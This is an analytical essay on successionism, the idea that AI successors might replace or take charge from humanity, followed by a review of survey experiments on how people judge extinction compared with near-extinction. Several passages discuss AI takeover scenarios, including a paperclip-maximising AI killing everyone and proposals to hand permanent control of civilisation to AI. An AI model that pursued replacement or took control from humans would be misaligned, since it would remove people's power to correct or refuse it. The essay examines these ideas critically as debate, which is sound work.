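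Panickssery could accept descendants who differ from us as much as we differ from apes, provided that each generation comes from the last and endorses the change. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She even thinks it might be fine for a computer to run through her family's future evolution at enormous speed, if the uploads really were her family and every life was fully lived. So she seems to favor a line of descent more than a kind of body.

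One reply is that biology also gives us impulses we are right to resist, such as the wish to hurt people who oppose us. It does, but acting on that impulse harms people, and parents usually harm nobody by favouring their own child. Favouring humans over AI successors is also harmless while the successors don't exist. If they come to exist and have interests of their own, the preference may harm them and will need a better defence.

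Suppose partiality toward humans only gives them extra weight, so that one human life counts as much as *k* equally good AI lives. On the total view, replacement is then better whenever the resources that support one human could support more than *k* AI systems. Someone who gave humans a thousandfold weight would have to accept replacement if those resources could support 1,001 AI systems. Because software is easy to copy, no reasonable weight is sure to be large enough to rule out replacement.

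A veto avoids this problem. Most people think that you may keep both kidneys even if giving one away would do more good, and that parents may refuse to exchange their child for a better one, or for ten better ones. If people have a similar permission to refuse replacement, they may do so even if replacement would do more good. A veto fits the family example better than extra weight does.

But partiality permits people to refuse to be replaced without obliging them to refuse. The family example also mixes partiality with ordinary rights, since killing or sterilizing people would be wrong even if they were strangers. A cleaner case is a couple choosing freely between having a baby and building an artificial child. Partiality entitles them to have the baby, but it doesn't entitle them to stop their neighbours from choosing the artificial child. If every couple chose an artificial child, humanity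 would end without anyone overriding anyone's preference. Partiality is therefore a good answer to Shiller's claim that humanity ought to step aside, but a weak objection to people who want to do so.

It also gives an AI system no reason to keep humans around, since the system might be partial to its own kind. In 2023 the statistician Olle Häggström and three co-authors wrote a letter to future AI systems, giving reasons to preserve humanity that were meant not to depend on a human point of view. Chakrabarti's *epistle to the successor* (2025) updated the letter.

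### The comparison with racism

When Page called Musk a speciesist, Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) tests Page's accusation by imagining that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. Alexander asks whether we should defeat them if we could do it with a trick such as a computer virus, and he bets that even Page would side with the humans. He adds that it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

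The story is convincing, but it is about self-defence. Alexander appeals to rights to life, liberty and property, and says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that didn't use force. A closer parallel to opposing peaceful replacement is wanting the population of 2200 to belong mostly to one's own race. Most of us would find that ugly even without violence, so it is fair to ask why wanting that population to be human is any better.

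Racial preferences concern traits that don't matter morally, whereas humans and AI systems may differ in whether they feel anything, which does matter. Racial preferences also insult and harm people who are already here, while preferring human descendants to AI systems that nobody has built yet does not. The accusation of prejudice would have more force if AI systems with moral standing lived among us and people still wanted to be rid of them. How much of people's reluctance reflects kinship and how much reflects prejudice is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have run experiments on bias against robots.

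Musk may no longer be a good example of the pro-human side. In October 2026, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", as Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Many readers took him to be endorsing the replacement of humanity, though he didn't say in the post what should happen to humans.

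### Consent

Another objection is that people alive today have not agreed to replacement. Most people want to go on living, and many also want humanity to go on. We think these wishes count, even though the dead don't suffer and nobody would be left to mind if humanity ended. A moral theory that gives almost no weight to what billions of people want for their own future needs very secure premises.

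Successionists can reply that majorities have often been wrong. But in the usual examples, such as slavery, the majority was ignoring the claims of people who already existed, which a majority that declines to create AI successors is not doing.

Häggström, whose essay on successionism Torres cites, thinks the public should at least have a say in whether to risk its survival. One of his readers argued that a 1% risk of extinction would be worth taking for the chance to cure living people. Häggström replied that ordinary people would dismiss such a calculation, and that someone should ask their permission before setting "the world on fire". The reader warned him not to assume he knew how a referendum would turn out, and would personally take the risk for a 99% chance that everyone lives a good life of 1,000 years. Häggström admitted that his evidence was anecdotal.

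Consent is also an issue for handover, the milder proposal in which humans survive but AI systems decide where civilization goes. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) writes that successionism doesn't seem common in San Francisco, but found handover alarmingly popular there. Someone building AI at a large company told Teslo that he didn't prefer to see humanity permanently disempowered, but saw no other option. Teslo asks whether most of humanity has consented to this. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) describes handover as extremely unpopular with the general public.

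People who oppose handover might object to losing control even if their survival was guaranteed, so their opposition isn't direct evidence that they oppose replacement. But anyone who gives up control permanently also gives up the power to refuse replacement later. Alexander has since moved towards handover. In a later essay that Teslo quotes, he says he would rather let a fully aligned, godlike AI choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity". People who agreed to that would be accepting in advance whatever the AI chose.

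People who are not yet born can't consent to anything, and on the person-affecting view, merely possible beings have no claims on us. That rules out claims by the AI systems that successionists want to create, but also claims by the human generations who would otherwise have lived. The objection to replacement then rests entirely on what living people want, including what they want for their descendants, and it would lapse if a whole generation stopped wanting descendants. If possible beings do have claims, then unborn AI systems have them as well as unborn humans, and there may be far more of the AI systems. Opponents of replacement can't count only the humans unless they appeal to partiality toward humans.

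Some children will be born whatever we decide. If the adults of 2040 voted to hand over control for good, a child born in 2041 would live with the result without having voted. Ordinary laws also bind later generations, but those generations can repeal them. Consent to something permanent seems to require asking each generation again, which is close to Panickssery's condition. Even that is an imperfect safeguard, because people tend to approve of the values they grew up with, and a generation raised largely by AI systems might endorse something that would have horrified its grandparents.

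Voluntary replacement would also be hard to complete. If 99% of the world's 8 billion people decided to have no children, the remaining 1% would number 80 million, more than enough to continue the species. The majority can't consent on their behalf, so a successionist who insists on consent should expect a smaller human population, not extinction, unless something pressures the holdouts.

That pressure need not involve violence. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* guesses that even a fairly smooth transition to superintelligence would lead to most biological humans dying, or dying out, some 10 to 80 years later. The people who don't die might be "ambiguously-consensually-uploaded". For example, someone might agree to upload because biological people can no longer afford land or food, and that decision would hardly be free.

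### What kind of successor?

Alexander can imagine futures that would put him on either side of the dispute. In an optimistic one, AI systems are like smarter humans. They live peacefully beside us for a while, then settle the galaxy, remember us fondly and make art that we would understand no better than a caveman would understand James Joyce. In a pessimistic one, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, with no consciousness, art or philosophy. By default he expects something in between, and whether he would call it a catastrophe depends on the details.

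He cares most about whether our successors would be conscious. If consciousness disappeared forever, he thinks everything of value might be lost. If we are lucky, anything clever enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are. But consciousness may accompany only a few of the many ways to process information, and AI may use the others. He would also be more willing to accept successors who were clearly separate individuals. Millions of copies of today's models run at once, but a society of them might work more like a hive than a nation.

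Finally, he hopes for art, science, philosophy and curiosity. An AI with almost any goal would develop some of these, since even one that only made paperclips would need physics. It might not develop music, which seems to be a side effect of how human brains happen to work.

An AI civilization could meet some of these conditions and not others. It might consist of a single enormous mind that is conscious and nearly always content, and that does superb physics because physics helps it expand. But that mind might have no interest in music or in any question without a practical use, and nobody to love or argue with. Another civilization might have ten billion separate AI systems that write novels, argue about philosophy and investigate questions with no practical use, but feel nothing.

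The second civilization meets more of Alexander's conditions, but he might still regard it as a total loss, because nobody in it is conscious to enjoy the novels. So meeting the other conditions can't make up for a lack of consciousness. For people who care only about experience, consciousness is the only condition, and the contented mind meets it. But those who want friendship, or a variety of lives, will think it has lost most of what made humanity worth continuing.

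The single mind is also a problem for the total view. If each mind counts once, replacing 8 billion people with one mind is a huge loss unless its life is billions of times better than a human one. If the amount of pleasant experience counts instead, one large mind could be worth as much as billions of small ones, but proponents then need a way to measure that amount.

In practice, we might be unable to tell a conscious successor from an unconscious one. AI systems that learn from human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not they have any, so the novelists in the second civilization would probably write convincingly about grief. The more a successor resembles us on the outside, the easier it would be to mistakenly believe it is conscious.

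Successionists can fairly answer that these are conditions for succession, not objections to it. If a successor could in principle meet them all, the remaining work is to understand consciousness and build that successor, which is roughly what Faggella proposes. Alexander partly agrees, though he still feels some resistance even when every condition is met. His main complaint is that the AI systems he could accept won't appear by default, while people like Page assume they will.

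He also doubts that humans will merge with AI, which would create a successor without displacing anyone. People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, he writes, and merging with an AI would mean rewiring every part of the brain. Pacemakers and cochlear implants are modest exceptions to his claim that people don't merge with their tools. His chess example is harder to dismiss. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a program could still beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. This suggests that even people who successfully merged with AI would soon fall behind AI systems with no human part. If so, people who hope for transformation may have to choose between staying human and giving way to something else.

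### Reasons to wait

A person can be open to AI successors and still think it is much too early to choose them, because extinction can't be reversed.

Waiting to find out whether a successor is worthy can be better than replacement now, even for someone who is almost sure that it is. Suppose a continued human future has a value of 0, a worthy successor 1, and an unworthy one −1. Someone who is 90% sure that the successor is worthy expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from replacement now. If people instead wait, find out, and step aside only for a worthy successor, the expected gain is 0.9, minus any loss from delay. If the delay loses 1% of that value, the gain is 0.891, which is still more than 0.8. For someone who is 99% sure, waiting remains slightly better (0.9801 against 0.98).

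This assumes that people would learn the answer and act on it. Suppose the chance of that is only *r*, and that otherwise humans stay in charge. Waiting is then worth 0.891*r* to the person who is 90% sure, and beats immediate replacement only if *r* is above about 90%. A person who is 60% sure expects to gain only 0.2 from going ahead, so waiting is better if *r* is above about 34%. A person who is 50% sure or less expects to gain nothing from going ahead. Irreversibility therefore gives people with serious doubts about AI successors a very good reason to wait, but it is a weaker reason for a confident successionist who expects humans to stay in charge whatever they learn.

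Waiting has its own dangers. Another catastrophe could strike in the meantime, a human dictatorship might entrench itself, or people might create great numbers of conscious AI systems and treat them badly. These outcomes could also be very hard to undo, so keeping humans in charge does not necessarily keep every option open.

It is also unclear whether the irreversible step is creating posthumans or letting them replace us. If posthumans would not keep us around, as Torres predicts, any waiting has to happen before anyone creates them. If they would leave room for us, it might be safe to create them and postpone the question of replacement indefinitely. There is some reason to hope they would, since a successor wise and kind enough to deserve the future would be unlikely to exclude us from it.

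### Successionism as an ideology

Some critics try to explain why people find successionism attractive. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit notes that the risks of AI are painful to think about. Ideas that make replacement seem desirable, heroic or inevitable relieve that pain, so we should expect them to spread whether or not they are true.

A 2026 essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, traced successionism partly to San Francisco, where the technology is impressive and much of human life looks broken, and partly to a habit of trusting impersonal procedures over human judgement. It also named a nobler source, the expansion of moral concern to women, racial minorities and animals.

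The essay's main argument is that abstract descriptions of what we value leave things out. It imagines a "forest successionist" who asks what you like about forests, then offers plastic plants and drones that have more of each thing you list. The offer is absurd because no list captures everything you value in a forest, and the same is presumably true of love or happiness. Defining value in terms of complexity works even worse, because on one standard mathematical measure, random noise is the most complex thing possible.

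A reader replied that the plastic forest was a straw man. A better forest might have redwood-sized trees, some bearing peaches, along with streams, glowing mushrooms, and no mosquitoes. The reader would love such a forest to exist, but not to replace every other forest. The reader also argued that successionism does not have to come from a formula. In fifty years, some people may know an AI so compassionate and wise that they would rather leave the world to it than have children. The reader thought that we should be very careful about irreversible changes, but that it was illegitimate to rule out every form of successionism now.

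The reply is persuasive against a permanent ban on the idea, but it is compatible with refusing to act on it for a long time. A psychological explanation of why people believe something doesn't show that it is false. Successionists could give a similar explanation of partiality toward humans, which evolution would have produced whether or not it was justified.

### Where the two sides disagree

Some of the disagreement is about facts:

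- Whether AI systems can be conscious, and whether we could tell. If they can't, most successionists would lose interest in replacement.
- Whether AI systems that ran civilization would leave room for humans. If they would, there is little reason to prefer replacement to coexistence.
- Whether people could merge with AI without soon becoming its least useful part.
- Whether governments and companies could actually wait, and whether humanity would learn enough in the meantime to choose well.

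The rest is moral, and would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts:

- Whether being one of our own kind is a reason to favour someone, or a bias we should try to overcome.
- Whether beings who don't exist yet have any claim on us to create them.
- Whether living people may refuse a future that would be better than their own.
- Whether individuality, art and friendship matter in themselves, or only because of the experiences they produce.

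## Do people judge extinction much worse than near-extinction?

Most people do not find extinction uniquely bad unless something prompts them to think about the future it would prevent. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from 2019 experiments by Schubert and colleagues. Philosophers had often cited Parfit's guess that most people would disagree with his view that extinction is much worse than near-extinction, but Schubert and colleagues write that nobody had tested that guess.

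### Is extinction bad at all?

The team first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad or not bad, and 78% said it would be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat lower shares, between 66% and 70%, in two American samples and a Chinese one whose participants could also answer "neither good nor bad".

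The 183 Americans felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent extinction (6.01 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7) and that they had a moral obligation to prevent it (5.69). They also leaned towards the view that funding this work is more important than funding areas such as education and health care (5.43). Schubert and colleagues suggest that people's failure to see extinction as uniquely bad could partly explain why societies spend so little on preventing it. These answers make that explanation look doubtful, since the deaths alone are reason enough to prevent extinction. (The answers don't show that people would accept cuts to schools or hospitals, though.)

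On average, participants expected the future to be about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future also thought extinction would be worse, and the correlation was fairly strong (0.51). The further-loss view predicts this, since a better future means a bigger loss. But generally optimistic people also rated extinction as worse (a correlation of 0.32), so some of the pattern may come from temperament. People who hate the idea of extinction may also prefer to believe in a good future. To test whether expectations about the future affect the judgment, the team next changed those expectations.

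### Parfit's question

The main experiment used 1,251 British adults from the Prolific panel. The researchers assigned them at random to five groups of about 250, and each group read a different version of Parfit's comparison. The control group read about three outcomes:

- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

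In the control group, 213 of 257 people (83%) ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and the death of everyone as the worst. Only these 213 then answered the main question, which was whether the difference in badness is greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% dead and everyone dead. Only 50 of them (23%) chose the second difference, which fits Parfit's prediction that most people would consider the first one greater.

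The researchers changed Parfit's wording slightly. They wrote "no catastrophe" instead of "peace" because peace has pleasant associations of its own, and they did not specify the kind of catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll to make recovery more plausible.

The other 77% may still think extinction is much worse than near-extinction, because participants only said which difference was greater, not by how much. Suppose someone rates no catastrophe at 0, near-extinction at −100 and extinction at −190. They think extinction is almost twice as bad as near-extinction, yet the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction (100) is still greater than the difference between near-extinction and extinction (90).

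The control text also doesn't mention extinction, the future, or what happens to the survivors, so participants had to make their own assumptions. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk about the experiments, Schubert (2018) acknowledged that people may believe humanity wouldn't recover after losing 80% of its members. Some of the 77% may therefore value the future as highly as Parfit did but be more pessimistic about the survivors' chances of recovery.

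Other respondents may just have subtracted the numbers. Going from 0 to 80 is a bigger jump than going from 80 to 100, and someone clicking through a paid survey might not think any further. But this can't be the whole explanation, because answers changed a lot in other versions of the question that used the same numbers.

### Four other versions

Schubert and colleagues thought people might feel so strongly for the victims that the number of deaths determines their judgment. They also thought people might neglect the long-term future or expect little from it. They wrote two versions that reduce the immediate harm to people, and two that draw attention to the future.

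In the zebra version, the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. The researchers expected people to feel less for a dead zebra than for a dead person, but still to care about the species. They chose zebras because their extinction would barely affect humans, whereas losing pigs or dogs would affect us a great deal.

The sterilization version is about humans again. Either 80% or 100% of people become unable to have children, but nobody dies. If everyone is sterile, the species still ends, but with much less immediate harm.

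A third group read the control text plus a reminder to consider the long-term consequences for humanity. They read that humanity could have a long future if it doesn't go extinct, even after a catastrophe that kills most people, because the survivors might recover, but that it would have no future if everyone died.

In the utopia version, humanity lives for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. If 80% of people die, humanity eventually returns to its original size and reaches the same utopia. If everyone dies, no humans ever live again, and all human knowledge and culture disappear for good.

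The team then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad. It gives this share first among people who gave the expected ranking, as Schubert and colleagues report it, and then among everyone.

| Version | UK, expected ranking | UK, everyone | US, expected ranking | US, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 19% | 16% |
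| Zebras | 44% | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| Sterilization | 47% | 38% | 29% | 26% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | 39% | 33% |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 67% | 60% |

Another 196 people, all students at the University of Oxford, read either the control or the utopia version. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 77% in the utopia version.

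### How much the victims matter

The zebra result suggests that people can see the end of a species as a special kind of loss. They seem less inclined to do so when the individuals are human. Sympathy for human victims is a natural explanation, but the two cases differ in other ways. We are used to thinking of wild animals as members of a species that needs protecting. Participants may also have found recovery easier to believe in for zebras, since many people have heard of an animal that came back from a small number of survivors. Zebras mainly need grass and other zebras to recover, while a human civilization also needs power stations, medicine and people who know how to make them.

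The sterilization version is a better test because it keeps the victims human, but its results are less clear. The share rose by 23 percentage points in Britain and by 10 in the United States, where the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). If the wording made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time, so the American result is weak evidence of an effect, not evidence that there was none. The same test gives p = 0.04 when it includes everyone who read the two versions. It seems more useful to ask why the effect was less than half as large as in Britain, but the experiment doesn't answer that.

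It is more surprising that so many people gave the same answer when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 53% of the British and 71% of the Americans still thought the step from no catastrophe to 80% sterile was greater than the step from 80% to everyone. If the deaths were the main reason people don't find extinction uniquely bad, we would expect most people to find it uniquely bad when nobody dies. Perhaps participants were thinking of people who want children and can't have them, since the first step adds four times as many of them as the second.

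The sterilization version doesn't hold everything else fixed either. Mentioning having children is likely to make people think about the next generation, so this version may work partly as a reminder of the future. Also, if everyone is sterile, the last people will grow old with nobody younger to grow their food or look after them, whereas if only 80% are sterile, there will still be some young people. Someone who holds the equivalence view could therefore find the second difference greater out of concern for people who are already alive.

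### What the reminder and the utopia add

In both countries, the reminder roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. In the 2018 talk, Schubert argued that the reminder added no real information and only highlighted inferences participants could have made anyway. That is mostly fair, although people who had assumed the survivors were doomed did learn that recovery was possible.

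A bigger worry is that participants may have guessed from the reminder which answer the researchers wanted. The guess is easy for someone who has just read "please remember to consider" the long-term consequences, followed by an explanation that only extinction rules out a future. The team registered its predictions in advance, which prevents researchers from changing their hypotheses after seeing the data but doesn't make a leading prompt neutral. The study also had no opposing reminder that emphasised suffering, and when an audience member asked about one, Schubert said the team hadn't considered it. If a few sentences about grief and pain moved people just as far in the opposite direction, that would show that people follow reminders, whatever they are about.

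The utopia version had the largest effect, but it changes several things at once. It makes the future certain to be long and extraordinarily good, makes humanity certain to recover, and adds a sentence about lost knowledge and culture to the description of extinction. Schubert called this "a very strong manipulation" and said it wasn't obvious that quite as many people would find extinction uniquely bad if the text were weaker.

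Schubert and colleagues conclude that the quality of the future makes people more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, because the utopia version had a larger effect than the reminder. The certainty of recovery could also explain some of that larger effect. Suppose someone cares a great deal about future generations and thinks the survivors have a 40% chance of rebuilding. In the reminder version, recovery is only possible, so this person should still choose the first difference, because near-extinction already destroys most of the expected future. In the utopia version, recovery is certain, so they should choose the second difference, even if they think a utopia is no better than the present. A version with certain recovery to a future about as good as today would show how much the utopia itself contributes.

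Such a version would also test whether people think about the future as the total view requires. On that view, if life today is good on balance, losing a long future is uniquely bad even if that future is no utopia. Yet only about half of the British group, and fewer Americans, found extinction uniquely bad when reminded that humanity could have a long future. If the quality of the future explains most of the remaining gap, many people must be judging the future by how good life in it would be, and giving little weight to how many people would live in it.

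In the talk, Schubert attributed much of the control result to pessimism, citing an earlier study in which people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present. He considered this good news, because a mistaken belief about the future is easier to correct than a deep moral conviction. However, the 183 Americans in the published survey showed little pessimism. Their average answer was 4.48, where 4 meant "about as good as the present world" and higher numbers meant better. They didn't expect a wonderful future, but that isn't clearly a mistake.

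The utopia group read about an extinction that takes away both humans and everything they have learned and made. This matters for the question of replacement because AI successors could preserve the knowledge and perhaps the culture, but not the humans. Since the text presents the two losses together, the experiment can't show which of them participants minded.

Even with all of this in the text, 23% of the British and 33% of the Americans who gave the expected ranking still found the first difference greater. Some of them presumably hold something like the equivalence view, while others may not have believed the story or read it carefully. People who firmly hold the equivalence view therefore seem to be a minority. This fits with a later finding by Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, that participants considered it good to create new happy people,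 which would be neutral on a person-affecting view.

### Counting everyone

Schubert and colleagues' percentages exclude everyone who didn't give the expected ranking. When asked about these people after the talk, Schubert said that online surveys always attract some answers that are hard to understand, and that he wouldn't read too much into them.

That is a reasonable view when only a few people depart from the expected ranking, but at Oxford 34 of the 99 students in the control group did. It seems unlikely that a third of them misread a list of three short sentences. Some may have thought it better for everyone to die at once than for a fifth of humanity to survive and grieve. Others may have thought the planet would be better off with fewer people, or with none. Any measure of how bad people think extinction would be should include these views, even if they seem odd.

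If none of the excluded people found extinction uniquely bad, the control shares fall to 50 of 257 in Britain (19%) and 27 of 164 in the United States (16%). If all of them did, the shares are 37% and 29%. Either way, people who found extinction uniquely bad were a minority of both control groups.

The recount makes more difference for the Oxford students. Schubert and colleagues report that 37% of them found extinction uniquely bad in the control version, and note that this is somewhat higher than among the public. Among all 99 students the figure is 24%, close to the British panel's 19%. The apparent difference between students and the public may come largely from leaving out so many students.

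Leaving people out can also undo the benefit of random assignment. If one version leads more people to give an unexpected ranking, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. In Britain, 83% of the control group gave the expected ranking, compared with 78% of the group that read the reminder. Counting everyone avoids this problem, and the effects remain. The reminder roughly doubles the share, from 19% to 39% in Britain and from 16% to 33% in the United States.

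Several of the paper's printed test statistics don't match its counts, which are more reliable. For the British zebra version, the paper gives a chi-squared value (a measure of how far two groups differ beyond what chance would produce) of 8.82, but the counts give about 20, and 8.82 is exactly the value for the American zebra version. For the utopia version, the paper gives 30.30, but the counts give about 119, and 30.30 is the correct value for the reminder. These look like copying errors, and they don't weaken the conclusions, because the correct values are all larger than the printed ones.

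The percentages may not represent the two countries well, because participants joined online surveys and only 35% of the British sample were women. The American and Oxford experiments produced the same main result, and Schubert and colleagues mention five supplementary studies that support it. But nobody outside the original team appears to have published a replication of the three-outcome task. Coleman and colleagues, whose team includes Caviola, confirmed that most people consider extinction bad but did not compare it with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people.

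### People who work to prevent extinction

The last experiment tested people who already care about extinction. The researchers advertised in the Effective Altruism Newsletter and in social media groups about reducing existential risk, and kept the 71 participants who named this as their most important cause and passed an attention check. In the control version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking (86%) found extinction uniquely bad. In the utopia version, 35 of 37 (95%) did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

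The sample was only 28 people, but even a cautious estimate of the true share is above two-thirds, compared with 23% of the British panel. Schubert and colleagues suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may be a key reason people devote themselves to preventing it.

People may also have started reading that newsletter or joined those groups because they were worried about AI or pandemics, and picked up the moral view later. They have probably come across the argument about humanity's long future, and some must have known Parfit's example. They are also likely to assume, without being told, that the future could be long and good and that survivors could recover, which would explain why the utopia text made so little difference to them. Their disagreement with the public may therefore come partly from different expectations about the future, as well as from different values.

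### Would reflection lead people to agree with Parfit?

Schubert and colleagues don't think the control group's answers represent people's considered views. They suggest that more people might find extinction uniquely bad if they reflected more carefully. Warren, reporting on the study for the British Psychological Society, attributes the neglect of extinction partly to cognitive biases that reflection might help people overcome.

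Calling the usual answer a bias assumes that Parfit was right. If the equivalence view is correct, people are right to think about the deaths, and the reminder misleads them. Elsewhere, Schubert and colleagues write more neutrally that the judgment "wasn't particularly stable" and that people's views may shift easily because the questions are hard and few people have thought about them. Unstable answers might change with reflection, but instability alone doesn't show in which direction.

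The reminder is also a poor substitute for reflection. A few sentences about humanity's long future give people one more consideration, which the researchers chose. If the same people thought for an hour, they might also wonder how much suffering a long future would contain, or whether people who never exist can lose anything.

The team's other evidence comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Meyer, Attali and colleagues gave 4,407 people a version in which a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer (*Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, 2024). Two-thirds answered that the hammer costs $30, but the correct answer is $15.

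In both the British and American samples, people who scored higher on the test were slightly more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues report odds ratios of 1.2 for the Americans and 1.6 for the British, but the 1.6 is probably a misprint, because the British coefficient of 0.15 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.16. If 1.16 is the effect of one more correct answer, it would raise a 30% chance of finding extinction uniquely bad to 33%.

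This could have several explanations other than reflection favouring Parfit's view. High scorers may just be more careful readers. The analysis pools all the versions, and the reminder and the utopia can only influence people who read them properly. Parfit's question also resembles one of the puzzles, since it has a quick answer that requires only subtraction. People who are good at resisting quick answers may resist this one without having thought about future generations. Meyer and colleagues also note that high scorers tend to be more patient and less religious, and either trait could affect how someone thinks about the end of humanity.

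Psychologists also disagree about whether the test measures reflection. A meta-analysis by Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022), *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, found that general intelligence and numerical ability account for 69% of the variation in cognitive reflection, and found no evidence of a separate reflection factor. Meyer and colleagues, whose team included researchers from both sides of the dispute, compared the test with ordinary maths questions of similar difficulty. The maths questions predicted numeracy better, but the reflection test was better at predicting everything else they measured, including people's beliefs, attitudes to risk and delay, and ability to avoid tempting mistakes in puzzles without maths.

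The newer study gives good reason to think the test measures more than mathematical ability. But Schubert and colleagues used it to compare people who reflect more with people who reflect less, which may not show how a person's judgment would change if they reflected more. Testing that would require an experiment that changes how much people reflect.

Caviola and colleagues ran an experiment on a related question. They asked Americans to compare imaginary civilizations, such as one with 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100 and one with 100,000 people at a level of 70. They told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think carefully. On a scale from 1 (definitely the small civilization) to 7 (definitely the large one), the average answer to this comparison was 3.51 for gut reactions and 4.21 after reflection. Across the comparisons, participants who reflected leaned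 more towards the civilization with more total happiness.

This supports the suggestion, because anyone who cares about total happiness has a reason to find the loss of a long and happy future uniquely bad. But reflection didn't move people very far. When the choice was between 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100 and a billion people at a level of 50, the average rose from 2.91 to 3.55, which still favored the smaller group. People who still reason like this after thinking hard are unlikely to find extinction uniquely bad just because of the number of lives it prevents. They would also need to be told that those lives will be very good.

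In a summary of two expert evaluations for the Unjournal, which commissions reviews of research, Reinstein called the paper a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about people's intuitions in general. The paper's participants were also choosing which civilization should exist, whereas Parfit's question is about losing one that already does. The obvious follow-up is to ask people the plain control version of Parfit's question after giving them one of the same two instructions, to trust their gut or to think long and hard.

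## How bad, how likely and how urgent people think extinction is

Parfit's question is only about how bad extinction would be. In five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction is and how much priority society should give to preventing it. In two of the studies, they ran experiments to try to raise the priority people give to prevention, but neither worked.

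| Date | Participants | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 185 Americans | Badness, likelihood and priority |
| January 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Experiment comparing extinction with the death of a city |
| February 2023 | 143 Chinese | Badness, likelihood and priority |
| March 2023 | 568 Americans | Experiment with training in expected value |
| March 2024 | 251 Americans | Badness, likelihood and a ranking of eight issues |

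### People who don't call extinction bad

About two-thirds of the participants in each of the three surveys said it would be bad if humans went extinct within a century. Most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad (25% of the American participants in 2022, 27% in 2024, and 21% of the Chinese participants). Fewer than one in ten in each survey said it would be good (6.5%, 6.8% and 9.1%).

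The answer "neither good nor bad" is hard to interpret. It doesn't fit the equivalence view very well, because most participants pictured an extinction with a great deal of suffering, which an equivalence theorist would call bad. Some participants may have ignored the dying and thought only about the world without humans. Others may have thought that the harm to humans and the benefit to other species cancel out, or may have had no opinion and picked the middle option.

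At least some of these answers were not firm. In 2024 the same people also rated how bad extinction would be, from 1 ("not bad at all") to 7 ("extremely bad"). The average was 5.56, and 74% chose a number above the midpoint, although only 66% had just called extinction bad. So at least 19 of the 85 people who had not called it bad then rated it 5 or higher. The second question may have influenced them slightly, since its scale had no option for saying that extinction would be good.

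Only 42 people across the three surveys said extinction would be good. Probably few of them misunderstood the word "extinction", because the 2024 question stated that no human being would ever live again. Some may share the environmental or antinatalist views of the pro-extinctionists, and others may have religious reasons. Matthew Billet of the University of California, Irvine, who studies beliefs about the end of the world, told the German broadcaster DW that people who expect a utopia afterwards can tolerate threats that distress others. Careless answers also matter more in a group this small. In China, 59 of the 202 people recruited failed an attention check. The researchers excluded them, but a few inattentive people could easily have passed the check and been among the 13 who chose "good".

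### Why the majority thinks it would be bad

The Americans surveyed in 2022 also rated reasons for thinking extinction good or bad. They most strongly supported three reasons for thinking it bad: it would cause the loss of all human progress, breach our duty to protect future generations, and cause pain to the people who die.

The first of these is a further-loss reason, and the third is central to the equivalence view. The duty to future generations is harder to classify, because someone can think we owe protection to whoever comes after us without thinking that the world is better for having more people in it.

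The loss of progress can matter this much to people even though most of those who answered the plain version of Parfit's question didn't find extinction uniquely bad. A list of reasons, much like Schubert and colleagues' reminder, brings up the future to people who might not have thought of it. People can also consider the loss of all progress a strong reason and still think that 6.4 billion deaths are worse.

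Participants judged a painless extinction less bad than a painful one, but on average still bad. This is weaker evidence for the further-loss view than it seems, because a painless extinction tonight would still deprive 8 billion people of the rest of their lives, and an equivalence theorist can count that as a harm. A better test would be to ask people about a generation that freely has no children and dies of old age. Most people imagined a catastrophe that kills everyone, so we also can't infer much from their answers about how they would judge a slow and peaceful end.

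### A longer humanity or a larger one

People may also want humanity to continue for reasons that have nothing to do with how many people live or how happy they are. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster, tested this by asking people to compare two histories:

- 1 billion people live at a time, for 300 years.
- 1 million people live at a time, for 300,000 years.

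Both histories contain the same total happiness and 300 billion years of human life, or 4 billion lives of 75 years each. People preferred the history in which humanity was smaller but lasted longer.

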